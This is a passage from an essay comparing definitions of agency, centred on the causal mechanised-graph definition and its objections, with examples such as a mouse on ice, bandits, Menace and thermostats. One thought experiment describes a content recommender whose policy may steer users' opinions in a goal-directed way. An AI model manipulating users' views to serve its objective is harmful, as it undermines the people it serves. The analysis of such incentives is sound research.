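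The sentence that introduces the influence test in the original paper describes it as checking whether the policy "still responds" after the cut, but an agent's policy should stop responding. Roman Leventov pointed this out in the discussion under the forum post by Kenton and colleagues. The paper's formal definition is more reliable here.

Once the terminal edges are known, the labels follow mechanically. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), an incoming terminal edge indicates a decision and an outgoing one indicates a utility. The only terminal edge in the mouse example runs from the cheese supply to the policy, so turn is a decision variable and cheese is a utility variable. Position is neither, so it is a *chance variable*. If a system has several decisions and utilities, those connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent.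 The result is a *game graph*. Game theorists draw these when they already know the players and what they want, but here the experimenter doesn't need to know either in advance.

### The mouse that always turns right, and the rock

At the original settings, the always-right mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time, as often as the adaptive mouse. After the cheese moves, it still goes right and succeeds only 30% of the time. Its policy is the same in every row of the table and would be the same at any other values of p and q. No mechanism edge enters its policy, so no terminal edge does either, and the procedure finds no decision, utility or agent. The result is an ordinary causal graph in which the mouse's turn affects where it ends up.

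The test gives the same result for the rock. The object-level variables are the rock's size and the flow of water, with an arrow from size to flow. The mechanism of flow includes the width of the pipe. Widening the pipe changes how the flow depends on the rock's size, but not the size itself, so no mechanism edge points to the candidate decision.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They call a variable an agent with respect to a given utility if its policy is a best response to every setting of the other mechanisms. The always-right mouse and the rock both meet this condition if we assign them a utility that is the same whatever happens. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such a description makes no false predictions, but also no informative ones. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as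 an agent whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which excludes both the always-right mouse and the rock.

### What the correctness theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure returns the right game graph under five assumptions. In plain words, these are:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, linked by causal paths from its decisions to its utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
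2. After any mechanism intervention, every agent adopts the best policy for its own utilities, given what the other agents do.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks among them in the same order of preference.
4. Terminal edges point only to the mechanisms of decision variables.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The main step of the proof makes the agent's task as simple as possible. By the first assumption, a causal path runs from each decision to one of the agent's utilities. By the fifth, the experimenter can make every variable along the path copy the one before it. For the mouse, this means ice with perfect grip (p = 1) and cheese that is always on the right (q = 1). Going right then always gets the mouse the cheese, so a mouse that satisfies the second assumption goes right. The experimenter then reverses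 the last link by putting the cheese always on the left (q = 0), and the mouse has to switch. This establishes the mechanism edge. If the experimenter instead makes the mouse's position independent of its turn, all policies are equally good, and by the third assumption the mouse does not switch without a reason. So the edge also passes the influence test.

The theorem starts from a system that already contains agents who optimise utilities and shows that the procedure recovers them, so it gives no independent reason to believe that anything which adapts is an agent. To show that the procedure never labels a non-decision as a decision, the proof relies on the fourth assumption, which comes close to stipulating that only agents adapt in the relevant way. Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the restrictive one because it rules out cases they would like to cover, such as a person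 and a robot assistant with a shared utility, whom the procedure merges into one agent. They describe the other assumptions as more benign, but that seems too generous to the fourth, at least for someone using the test to decide what an agent is.

Without the full set of assumptions, the procedure can still find every decision that meets four weaker conditions:

- The model includes either the agent's utility variable or some variable on the path from the decision to it.
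- The agent cares about that variable enough for it to shape its behaviour.
- The available mechanism interventions change which policy is best.
- The experimenter carries them out so that the agent's policy can respond.

None of these conditions requires the mouse to be perfectly rational. It only has to tend to head for the more likely square. Because some of the decisions the procedure finds may then be false positives, finding no decision under the weaker conditions is good evidence that there is no agent, but finding one only identifies a candidate. In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) cautiously describe the method as discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

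The method also works in reverse. Another algorithm starts from a game graph and works out which mechanisms a rational policy should respond to, drawing a mechanism edge wherever knowing how one variable works could change which policy is best for a decision. For the mouse, it returns the same two edges, from the ice and the cheese supply. Someone who believes a system is an agent with a particular goal can therefore use the algorithm to predict which experiments should change the system's policy.

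### How learning becomes an arrow

In the mouse example, the mechanism edge seems to run directly from the cheese supply to the policy. Kenton and colleagues explain where such an edge comes from using a *bandit algorithm*, a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. It is named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, so each option is called an "arm".

Suppose there are two rounds. In each, the algorithm's policy determines which arm it plays, and the payout rates determine how likely that arm is to give a reward. The policy in round two depends on the arm and the reward in round one, because the algorithm learns from them. So influence runs in this order:

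payout rates in round one → reward in round one → policy in round two

Getting the two-layer graph takes two steps. The first leaves out the arm and reward of round one, so the path through that reward becomes a direct arrow from the payout rates to the later policy. The second merges the two rounds' policies into one variable and their payout rates into another. Observing a merged variable means observing it in round two, whereas intervening on it means setting it in both rounds. The resulting graph has a mechanism edge from the payout rates to the policy, which represents all the learning without showing its steps.

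For example, suppose an algorithm plays arm A first, then stays with an arm that pays out and switches after one that doesn't. If arm A pays out 80% of the time and arm B 20%, the algorithm plays A in round two with probability 0.8. If the two rates are swapped in both rounds, that probability falls to 0.2, so the policy has responded to the payout rates.

Kenton and colleagues mark the edge in their bandit example as terminal because reward has no effects in the model, so it passes the own-sake test. Whether a bandit algorithm also passes the influence test depends on how it learns, and the stay-or-switch rule fails. If both arms pay 80% of the time, the algorithm stays with A with probability 0.8. If both pay 20% of the time, it stays with probability 0.2. Its policy therefore responds to the payout rates even when its choice has no effect on the reward. A better learner would play both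 arms many times and then pick the one with the higher average. When the arms pay equally well, it would have no systematic preference between them, whatever the common rate. So learning from reward is not quite enough to meet the causal definition, because the policy also has to respond to the difference that the choice makes.

Tom Everitt later thought that the paper should have given this example more prominence. He was replying to Ryan Carey, who had objected under the forum post by Kenton and colleagues that the definition works only after someone has sorted the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. Everitt answered that the sorting comes naturally in a repeated game, but the objection reappears in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote.

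### The future influencing the past

The mechanism edges in the mouse's graph run in the opposite direction to the object-level edges, which is why Kenton and colleagues compare their definition with Scott Garrabrant's. Garrabrant's *Saving Time* (2021) defines agency as "time travel". An agent models the future consequences of its actions and chooses on that basis, so in a sense the consequences cause the action.

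He resolves the apparent paradox by distinguishing the physical consequences, which come after the choice, from an abstract model of them, which comes before it. The causal definition relies on a similar distinction, since the standing cheese supply influences the mouse's turn today, not the piece of cheese it gets today.

The two accounts still differ over what comes before the action. For Garrabrant, it is the agent's model, which may be wrong. In the mouse's graph, it is the actual cheese supply, and the mouse's beliefs about that supply are part of the arrow, not a separate variable. The man who dances for rain fits Garrabrant's description well because he acts on a model of the consequences, but his policy may not change even if the actual effect of his dancing does. Garrabrant also thought that standard causal graphs work badly when some variables are abstract versions of others, since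 the natural arrow runs from the detailed version to the abstract one, but an agent's model has to come first. Mechanised models avoid part of this difficulty by treating the cheese supply as a separate variable that an experimenter can set, instead of as a summary of the outcomes.

### Running the test in practice

Everitt tentatively estimated that the procedure would take work on the order of N² for N variables. That matches the number of ordered pairs, but the basic version of leave-one-out discovery also tries every setting of the other variables before ruling out an arrow. If each of the mouse's six variables had only two values, there would be 16 settings for each of the thirty pairs, or up to 480 comparisons. With twenty such variables, there would be up to almost 100 million. When the policy is the variable being observed, the animal must also learn two new sets of conditions for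 each comparison. Kenton and colleagues point out that more efficient discovery algorithms exist, though they usually require further assumptions. They think experiments are most feasible in software simulations, where they require few resources.

Outside a simulation, running the experiments may be the harder problem. Baltieri (2023), in *First-principles definitions of agents*, lists the difficulty of real-world interventions among the limitations of the approach, along with its reliance on variables chosen in advance. He also asks whether agency should require repeated observations. That requirement seems odd, since a person can decide once, under conditions that never recur, and still be an agent. But repetition is only one way for a system to learn of a change, and a person can be told about it instead. The need for repetition is a more serious problem for an experimenter studying an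 animal or a machine that can't be informed in any other way.

Leventov went further and argued that the procedure isn't a valid empirical method. If nobody can set a mechanism variable, and its only visible sign is the object-level variable it governs, he said, then the modeller has imagined it and it could be anything. Kenton and colleagues already advise modellers to use only variables, including mechanisms, that they clearly know how to measure and set. The ice and the cheese supply easily meet this requirement, but the mechanism behind a voter's choice or a country's foreign policy probably doesn't. Under that advice, the procedure doesn't apply to the systems that worry Leventov. His objection restricts where the procedure can be used, but doesn't show that it gives wrong answers when the requirement is met.

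Carey concluded that there is still no full procedure for identifying agents, and that the definition mostly clarifies how hard the task is. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original paper, call its algorithm "theoretical rather than something that can be applied in practice". They also see its strictly yes-or-no answer as a weakness. Everitt accepted much of this. He said he wanted a simple formal language that makes the assumptions in an informal argument explicit, and had never aimed to discover causal graphs automatically.

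The paper's own examples are thought experiments about AI systems. One concerns a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. In 2021, Everitt and other colleagues had argued that such a system would have no incentive to change users' opinions, because its utility depended on the model and not on what users later did. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if users' opinions responded differently to the recommended content. If the developers had trained the model on past users' clicks, as is common, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendation policy. A chain of mechanism edges then runs from the way content affects users' opinions to the system's policy, which suggests that the system influences those opinions in a goal-directed way. If the predictions came from some other source, the chain could be absent. The earlier diagram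 was the same in both cases, so it could not show whether the system was safe.

The other example is an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the best prediction. If someone changes how actions affect the world but keeps the critic's predictions the same, the actor behaves as before, because it only follows the predictions. If the critic is free to respond, it changes its predictions to keep them accurate. The procedure therefore finds two agents, an actor that optimises for a high prediction and a critic that optimises for an accurate one. Neither has the reward itself as its utility, although the system as a whole seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser graph, which leaves out the critic, is also accurate and shows a single agent pursuing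 reward. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that the coarser model is a faithful simplification of the detailed one, and that its single agent does optimise the reward.

The number of agents can thus depend on how much detail a model includes. Everitt expected this. He also expected, without proof, that merging variables would not affect whether the procedure finds any agent at all. Jørgensen and colleagues have since proved part of this. If a modeller combines several variables whose mechanisms don't respond to anything, the combined variable cannot be a non-trivial agent, provided that the coarser model can reproduce every relevant intervention and keeps all the information about that variable's causes. The result doesn't rule out that combining variables could hide an agent that a more detailed model would have shown.

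## Other definitions built on adaptation

Several definitions of agency besides the causal one require adaptation, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2013) describes an intuition they share, which is that we tend to ascribe less agency to an animal when its behaviour is obviously automatic or repetitive, as when a honeybee keeps bouncing against a pane of glass. The bee follows the same rule each time, learns nothing from hitting the glass, and will starve if it stays at the window. The definitions differ over which of these failures matters.

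The rock and the thermostat help show how these definitions differ. So does the rat that learned to press a lever for food and would now keep pressing even if the lever were disconnected. The question is only whether the rat acts as an agent when it presses the lever, since it does many other things.

### Changeable rules

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J.W. Sanders wanted to know whether a computer program could be a source of moral good or evil without having a mind. For this they needed an account of agency that doesn't mention minds. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they define agency relative to a *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features that an observer chooses to record. At a given level, an agent has three properties:

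- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes.

Floridi's later book, *The Ethics of Information* (2013), explains the purpose of these conditions. If anything that affects its surroundings were an agent, an earthquake would be one. Floridi includes adaptability so that an observer can regard the agent as learning its own way of operating from experience. Adaptability also bears on who is to blame for what a program does. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, raises the question of whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour.

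Floridi illustrates the conditions with things that someone might watch through a video camera for thirty seconds. A rock has none of the three properties. A pendulum is autonomous, because it keeps moving without a stimulus, but it is neither interactive nor adaptable. A postbox is only interactive. A human being has all three properties. Surprisingly, Floridi lists the thermostat as interactive and adaptable but not autonomous, so it isn't an agent. Most other writers who exclude the thermostat do so because it doesn't adapt.

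Later in the same chapter, Floridi describes a hospital thermostat that also monitors the patients, and he calls this one "neither autonomous nor adaptive". The difference may come from the levels of abstraction. Someone with only a video camera might mistake the heater's switching on and off for a change of rule, but someone who records the temperature readings can see that it follows a single rule.

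The book's most detailed example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it might face. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour represents a move. To choose a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator removes the beads Menace played if it lost, doubles them if it drew, and quadruples them if it won. Suppose a box has one bead for each of four moves, each with a 25% chance. If Menace plays one of them and wins, that colour has four beads out of seven, or a 57% chance. After enough games, Menace never loses.

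Someone who watches a single game has no evidence that Menace's way of choosing moves ever changes, so at that level it is not adaptable. Someone who watches a long series of games sees its play improve, so at that level it is adaptable and therefore an agent. But someone who opens the boxes can see that the beads are part of the machine's state, and that the rule for drawing, adding and removing them never changes. At that level Menace is not adaptable or an agent.

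One objection is that a system shouldn't stop being an agent because someone finds out how it works. By the same reasoning, a neuroscientist who completely understood a person's brain might have to conclude that the person was not an agent. Floridi replies that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose, and that the purpose has to justify the choice. Most users of current software cannot inspect its code, so a level that hides the code is appropriate for them. This answers the charge that the choice is arbitrary, but it has the odd consequence that if a company published a program's code, the program could stop being an agent for the people who read it, even though it would behave exactly as before.

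The causal definition also depends on an observer's choices, but it handles this case better. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game, Menace would gradually stop completing rows, whether or not anyone had looked inside the boxes.

Floridi and Sanders also don't require that the rules change for a purpose. Floridi considers adding a condition about goals and decides against it, partly because he wants the account to cover groups and institutions. As a result, the account can count SmartPaint as an agent. SmartPaint is a coating whose electrical properties change when the structure underneath vibrates in a way that may lead to cracks. Floridi says it is an agent at a level of abstraction that includes the vibrations and the paint's properties but leaves out how the paint works. Nothing suggests that the paint would respond differently if its response stopped being useful,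 so it would fail the adaptation criterion.

### Past learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only learning can put thought in control. He developed this view from the 1980s onwards and applied it to the boundary between agents and other things in *Machines, plants and animals* (1999). According to Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, an output of a certain type is an action for Dretske when it meets these conditions:

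1. The system has a type of internal state that is correlated with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly *because* the state is correlated with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When red pellets are in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks at some pellets while exploring and finds that they taste good, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. The connection forms because the state correlates with red pellets. For Dretske, the state thereby comes to represent red pellets, and what it represents helps to explain why the bird pecks.

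A thermostat also has an internal state that is correlated with low temperature and turns on the heating, but this state is connected to the heating because somebody wired it that way. Similarly, Dretske discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must be correlated with the season, but the plant didn't learn to respond to it.

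Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One reply is that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents. Butlin finds this unsatisfying, and it does assume that they are not agents. He suggests that agents should have some independence from the information that went into their original form. A defender can add that learning changes the individual, whereas natural selection changes which individuals exist. The bird that now eats red pellets used to ignore them, but no gilia ever learned to change colour. This difference is real, but that doesn't show that it matters for agency, since a second bird could be born with the same preference for red pellets and behave in exactly the same way.

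Butlin accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument, but he thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigns a probability to each category for a given image, and a learning algorithm then adjusts its weights to make the correct one more probable. Some pattern of activity inside the network becomes correlated with pictures of pandas, and training strengthens the link between this pattern and the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all the conditions, but Butlin doesn't think it pursues any goal, even though it has a function, as a heart does.

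He proposes that an agent must also be capable of *instrumental* behaviour, which means producing outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole series of interactions. His example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level in 2015. DQN estimates the long-run value Q of each action in each state, and after acting it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

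error = R + γQ(next state, best next action) − Q(state, action)

Here R is the immediate reward, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the system is playing a game in which it can take a coin worth 1 point or open a door to a treasure worth 10. Opening the door earns nothing, and taking either the coin or the treasure ends the game. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each correction covers half the error. The first time the system takes the treasure, the error is 10, so its estimate for taking the treasure rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for taking the coin can never exceed 1, so the system then opens the door because of the treasure it leads to.

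AlexNet cannot learn anything like this, because its label for one image has no effect on which image comes next. Butlin's amendment brings Dretske's definition closer to the causal one, since the effects of a system's outputs now matter. But both Dretske and Butlin define agency by a system's history. If someone froze DQN's weights after training and then changed the game, DQN would still have the same history, so they would presumably still count it as an agent.

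### Self-maintenance

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), take living cells as their model. They start from the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to its own goals or norms, in some environment. Several of their examples have some of these features but not all. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her own tremors, but the tremors don't serve any norm of hers. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's need, but the kitten isn't acting. A bacterium that swims toward food produces its own movement and meets its own needs by moving, so they count it as an agent.

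Their full definition concerns a system's *coupling* with its environment, which is the way the two affect each other. A system is an agent for a particular coupling if and only if:

1. It is an open autonomous system. This means that it is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down in isolation. The network also depends on certain conditions in the environment.
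2. It modulates the coupling adaptively. This means that it alters the constraints on how it and the environment interact, and that the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make it up.

The definition includes adaptation because success and failure have to matter to the system itself. A bacterium can fail to find food, and its metabolism then stops, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. An observer can invent a standard and judge a robot by it, but that standard belongs to the observer. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system is not a good model of an agent if it only optimises a function fixed from outside.

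"Adaptive" here means roughly "helps to keep the system going", whether or not the system would change its policy in new circumstances. A bacterium that follows one fixed rule for its whole life could still be an agent, provided the rule keeps bringing it food. A chess program that finds a new strategy for each opponent adapts in the sense of the causal definition, but its survival doesn't depend on the result.

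Abel and colleagues base their account of agency on this one, but they list adaptivity separately from having a goal. For them, adaptivity is about whether and how much a system's outputs depend on its inputs. This removes the connection with survival, so their version can apply to a thermostat, their main example.

One objection is that people often act in ways that don't help sustain them. A hunger striker refuses food, and it would be strange to deny that this is an action. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the processes an agent maintains need not be biological, because they allow that habits, patterns of brain activity and social processes can also sustain themselves. The hunger striker may then be maintaining a commitment, even though this harms her body. This reply handles the example but makes the definition much less restrictive, since if maintaining any self-sustaining process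 is enough, it is hard to think of a regular behaviour that doesn't qualify. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between norms and adaptive regulation needs more work, and they leave open how to classify reflexes, which help an organism but operate independently of the rest of it.

### Functional agency

Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research, in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, base their definition on the causal one. A system has *functional agency* if it has three capacities:

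- **Action generation:** it can generate actions in the direction of some objective, using information from its environment.
- **Outcome model:** it can represent how actions are related to outcomes.
- **Adaptation:** it can adapt its behaviour to changes in the outcome model in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

The definition of functional agency includes adaptation because a system without it could not remain goal-directed once its actions started to have different results. Under this definition, functional agency also comes in degrees. The simplest adaptation is *contextual*, as when a language model adjusts its answers to the conversation so far. *Parametric* adaptation changes the relation between what the system observes and what it does. For example, some robotic grippers can learn to compensate when one of their fingers becomes less responsive. Humans are also capable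 of *reflective* adaptation, such as giving up trial and error and looking for a general rule.

This definition is stricter than the causal one because it requires an outcome model. It may also be more lenient, because the behaviour has to follow changes in the model but not necessarily changes in the world. The man who dances for rain would pass if he stopped once he became convinced that dancing didn't work. However, the paper doesn't separate the model from the world very clearly. Its example of a change in the outcome model is the unresponsive finger, but that is a change in the gripper's body, which changes the model only if the system notices it.

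Someone might object that an outcome model is unnecessary, since Menace contains only beads and would still learn new moves if the rules of the game changed. The reply would be that outcome models also come in degrees. Miehling and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking, in which the lowest level is association, the next is knowing the effects of actions, and the highest is imagining what would have happened otherwise. The number of beads of each colour records an association between a move and its past results, so Menace has an outcome model of the lowest kind. But then requiring an outcome model adds little to requiring adaptation, since any system that learns from results has to store some trace of them.

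### How the verdicts differ

The table sets these four definitions beside the causal one.

| Definition | What adaptation means | Rock | Thermostat | Rat's fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal definition | The policy would change if actions had different effects | No | Depends on whether its designers count as part of it | No |
| Changeable rules | The system can change its own transition rules | No | No | Depends on the period observed |
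| Past learning | The system learned the behaviour because of what an internal state indicates | No | No | Yes |
| Self-maintenance | The behaviour helps to keep the system going | No | No | Depends on what the habit maintains |
| Functional agency | Behaviour follows changes in an outcome model | No | No | No |

All five definitions exclude the rock. It has learned nothing, has no outcome model, and doesn't need to maintain itself, because it would go on existing without doing anything. Floridi adds that a rock would count as interactive if someone watched it long enough to see erosion, but still not as adaptable.

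Most of the definitions also agree that a thermostat is not an agent, but they differ on what would make it one. For Floridi, it would have to be autonomous and able to regulate its own criteria for switching. For Dretske, it would have to learn. Suppose a thermostat learned from its owners' corrections to start heating at half past five, because they get up at six. Its clock would then control the heating partly because of what the clock indicates. But if someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the house, this thermostat might go on switching it on every morning. To have functional agency, it would also have to detect that the heater now cools the house and change its behaviour. None of this would satisfy Barandiaran and colleagues, because the thermostat would still be serving its owners' comfort. Its continued existence would have to depend on the temperature, and its parts would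 have to sustain one another.

The definitions differ most on the rat. On Dretske's view, its pressing is an action, even though the habit has since become rigid, because the rat learned to press when it saw the lever and the lever was associated with food. Under the causal definition and functional agency, the pressing doesn't qualify, because the rat would keep pressing whatever the result. For Floridi and Sanders, the answer depends on how long the rat is observed. Someone who watched the whole training would see the rat's rules change, but someone who arrived after the habit had set would not.

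On the self-maintenance view, whether the rat counts as an agent can change when someone cuts the wire. Pressing keeps the rat alive until then, but afterwards it only wastes energy, unless we count the habit itself as one of the processes that pressing maintains. The other definitions don't distinguish the two periods, because the rat's policy doesn't change. Any definition that ties agency to actual benefit would have the same odd result, that the rat's agency depends on a wire it can't see.

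Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Dretske's account helps explain why the rat presses the lever: pressing it used to bring food. The causal definition and functional agency are more useful for predicting what the rat will do when the lever stops working, because the rat's history is a poor guide to that.

### Adaptation as one mark among several

Some recent work on AI treats adaptation as a matter of degree among agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey ways to evaluate agents along five dimensions: interaction with the environment, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, coherence over time, and learning and adaptation, which they define as the ability to improve performance and modify behaviour. They note that a purely reactive agent, which responds to stimuli by fixed rules, is not adaptable, because it can act only in situations that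 someone fully considered in advance. But they still call it an agent. By contrast, Kagan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if its rule for responding changes.

Lassiter and Bent take their dimensions from Bent's earlier *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, which also sets minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable effect on its environment, behave in a goal-directed way, and keep track of the environment's state between interactions. Learning and adaptation only affects how "agentic" a system is once it meets these requirements. This suits Bent's aim of giving researchers a practical vocabulary for systems they already call agents. A warehouse robot that plans its routes and keeps track of the shelves could qualify even if it never learned anything.

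In its details, however, Bent's definition requires an agent's goals to be adaptive and not "fixed optimization targets". Taken literally, this is almost the reverse of the adaptation criterion, which tests whether a system will find new means to the same end. The firm that always maximises profit by changing its price when the market changes would pass the causal test and fail Bent's. A more charitable reading is that only intermediate goals have to adapt, since Bent allows people to set an agent's objectives from outside. A robot would then have to stop heading for a door it found locked, while still trying to deliver its parcel. On this reading, Bent's requirement is close to the adaptation criterion, although a robot could meet it with a fixed rule that listed a second door to try.

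## When a fixed rule counts as a changing policy

A delivery robot finds a door locked and goes to another one. It seems to have followed a fixed rule if its program lists the second door as a fallback, and to have changed its policy if it had to work out a new route. But the procedure for working out routes is also in its program, so one could say that the robot follows a fixed rule in both cases, with a longer rule in the second. The main technical objection to the adaptation criterion is that it relies on a boundary between responding to an input and changing one's policy, which an observer can seemingly draw anywhere.

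### The mouse and the sign

Suppose a sign in the starting square tells the mouse on the ice which side has the cheese 90% of the time. The mouse always heads where the sign points. With the ice at its original setting (p = 0.75), it gets the cheese 70% of the time. Then the cheese supply moves from right to left, someone turns the sign round, and the mouse starts heading left.

Whether the mouse's policy changed depends on how we describe the sign. If we count the sign as something the mouse observes, its policy is "head where the sign points" both before and after the move. Only the output changed, as it does when the rain sensor shuts off the sprinkler on a wet day, so under this description the mouse hasn't adapted.

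If we count the sign as part of the environment, along with the cheese supply, the mouse's rule has no observation to use, and its policy is just the direction it heads. That policy was "right" while q was 0.9 and became "left" when q fell to 0.1. The effects of the mouse's actions changed and its policy changed with them, as the criterion requires, even though the mouse made the same turns under both descriptions.

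There is a general argument that any adaptive system also follows some fixed rule. The criterion considers only changes that the system can learn of, and this information has to reach the system somehow, through a sign, a notice or the results of earlier attempts. So we can write down a larger rule that takes everything the system has received so far and gives its next output, and this rule stays the same when the environment changes. For the mouse that learns from experience, the larger rule is to estimate p and q from past runs, head left if one estimate is above 0.5 and the other below it, and otherwise head right. No change to the ice or the cheese alters that rule. The criterion would be unfair to the system if it included changes the system couldn't learn of, but excluding them guarantees that there is a description in which the system never adapts.

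### One causal model, two verdicts

MacDermott and colleagues make this objection to the causal definition in particular. Like Ryan Carey, they point out that someone first has to sort the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, and they add that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, with equal probability, and heads toward it. In an ordinary causal graph with three variables, the cheese's location affects where the mouse heads, and both affect whether it gets the cheese. None of these variables is a mechanism, so the procedure finds no mechanism edges and reports no agent. Representing the same example with mechanism variables gives it the structure of the original mouse on the ice, and the procedure then finds an agent. MacDermott and colleagues regard the two versions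 as "essentially the same causal model", so they conclude that the verdict depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

The objection is correct that the procedure takes the sorting as given. However, relabelling matters less than the example suggests, because the causal definition requires more than a changing policy. Under its influence test, the policy must also stop responding when the system's output no longer has any effect.

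The mouse that follows the sign fails this test even if we count the sign as part of the environment. If the ice is so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side (p = 0.5), it still follows the sign, although the way it turns no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese. If the ice usually carries it to the side opposite the one it heads for (p = 0.25), it still follows the sign and gets the cheese only 30% of the time, when it could get it 70% of the time by heading the other way.

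In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the cheese is on either the left or the right, and heading toward it works in both cases. The example doesn't cover what the mouse would do if its movements made no difference, so the influence test can't be applied. Kenton and colleagues guarantee a correct graph only when the experimenter can cut every variable off from its causes. With that wider range of experiments, some mice would pass the test and others would fail.

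The objection still applies to a cleverer mouse. Suppose a sign shows both p and q, and the mouse has an inborn rule for combining them correctly. The table compares this mouse with two simpler ones.

| Mouse | Policy if signs count as observations | Policy if signs count as part of the environment | Agent if signs count as part of the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads right | Fixed | Fixed | No |
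| Heads where the sign points | Fixed | Changes with the cheese supply | No |
| Combines p and q correctly | Fixed | Changes with the ice and the cheese supply | Yes |

Whether the mouse that combines p and q counts as an agent depends on how the signs are classified. It passes every test in the procedure if the signs count as part of the environment, but none of the three mice is an agent if they count as observations.

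MacDermott and colleagues avoid the sorting problem by measuring goal-directedness in ordinary causal graphs, without mechanism variables. Their measure is roughly how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. It gives the same score to both versions of their mouse. But they acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the goal may concern. If a goal can concern the system's own actions, every system with a deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because one can assume that its goal is to do exactly what it does. So one must still choose which variables to consider, even though one no longer has to sort them.

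### Adaptive to what?

Control engineers faced the same problem in the 1950s and 1960s, when they were building self-adjusting controllers and had to say how these differed from other controllers. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that adaptivity is always relative to something, such as a class of inputs. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* quotes his conclusion that "every system is adaptive with respect to" something, so that the useful question is what a given system is adaptive to. On this view, the rain sensor is adaptive to the weather but not to a change in how water affects the lawn.

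*Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article from later in the decade, explains this relativity by dividing an adaptive controller into two levels. The lower level applies a control policy, which turns inputs into outputs, and the upper level selects that policy from a set of allowed policies. But one can often regard a single policy as a set of simpler policies with a selector on top, so whether a controller has two levels depends on which policies one allows at the lower level.

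The article's example is a relay controller, which pushes with full force in one direction or the other, however large the error. If its full force is 10 volts, it applies 10 volts per degree when the error is 1 degree and 2 volts per degree when the error is 5 degrees. Engineers at the time mostly thought in terms of linear controllers, which apply the same number of volts per degree whatever the error. Compared with those, the relay seems to keep switching from one linear policy to another, and some engineers classified it as "passively adaptive". If we add relays to the set of allowed policies, the relay applies a single policy throughout and no longer counts as adaptive.

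Whether a thermostat changes its policy depends on which policies we allow. If the allowed policies are "always on" and "always off", the thermostat switches between them all day as the temperature changes. If they include "on when the room is cold, off when it is warm", the thermostat follows that one policy from the day it is installed.

*Adaptive Control Theory* accepts this arbitrariness. Engineers want a flexible notion of adaptation because controllers now considered adaptive become ordinary components in later designs. Once people agree on a point of view, they can use well-defined procedures to determine how adaptive a controller is.

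The article also describes a difference that doesn't depend on whether we call a system's behaviour one policy or many. If someone reverses the sign of the input to a simple servo (a device that keeps correcting its position toward a target), its corrections make the error worse and it oscillates. A person tracking a moving target by hand notices the reversal and changes the direction of their corrections in less than half a second. The article calls the servo *open-loop* adaptive, because it responds to conditions without checking whether its response works, and the person *closed-loop* adaptive, because people also monitor how well their current policy is working.

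### Every system can seem to keep learning

A theorem from reinforcement learning extends this relativity as far as possible. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a system that never stops learning. This requires distinguishing a system that is still searching for a policy from one that has settled on one.

The paper defines a *history* h as the sequence of actions and observations so far, and an agent λ as any function that takes a history and gives a probability for each possible action. This definition is very broad and includes the mouse that always turns right. The paper explicitly makes no real distinction between an agent and a policy.

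An *agent basis* is any non-empty set of such functions, and a *learning rule* σ selects one member of the basis for each history. The basis *generates* λ if some learning rule satisfies

λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

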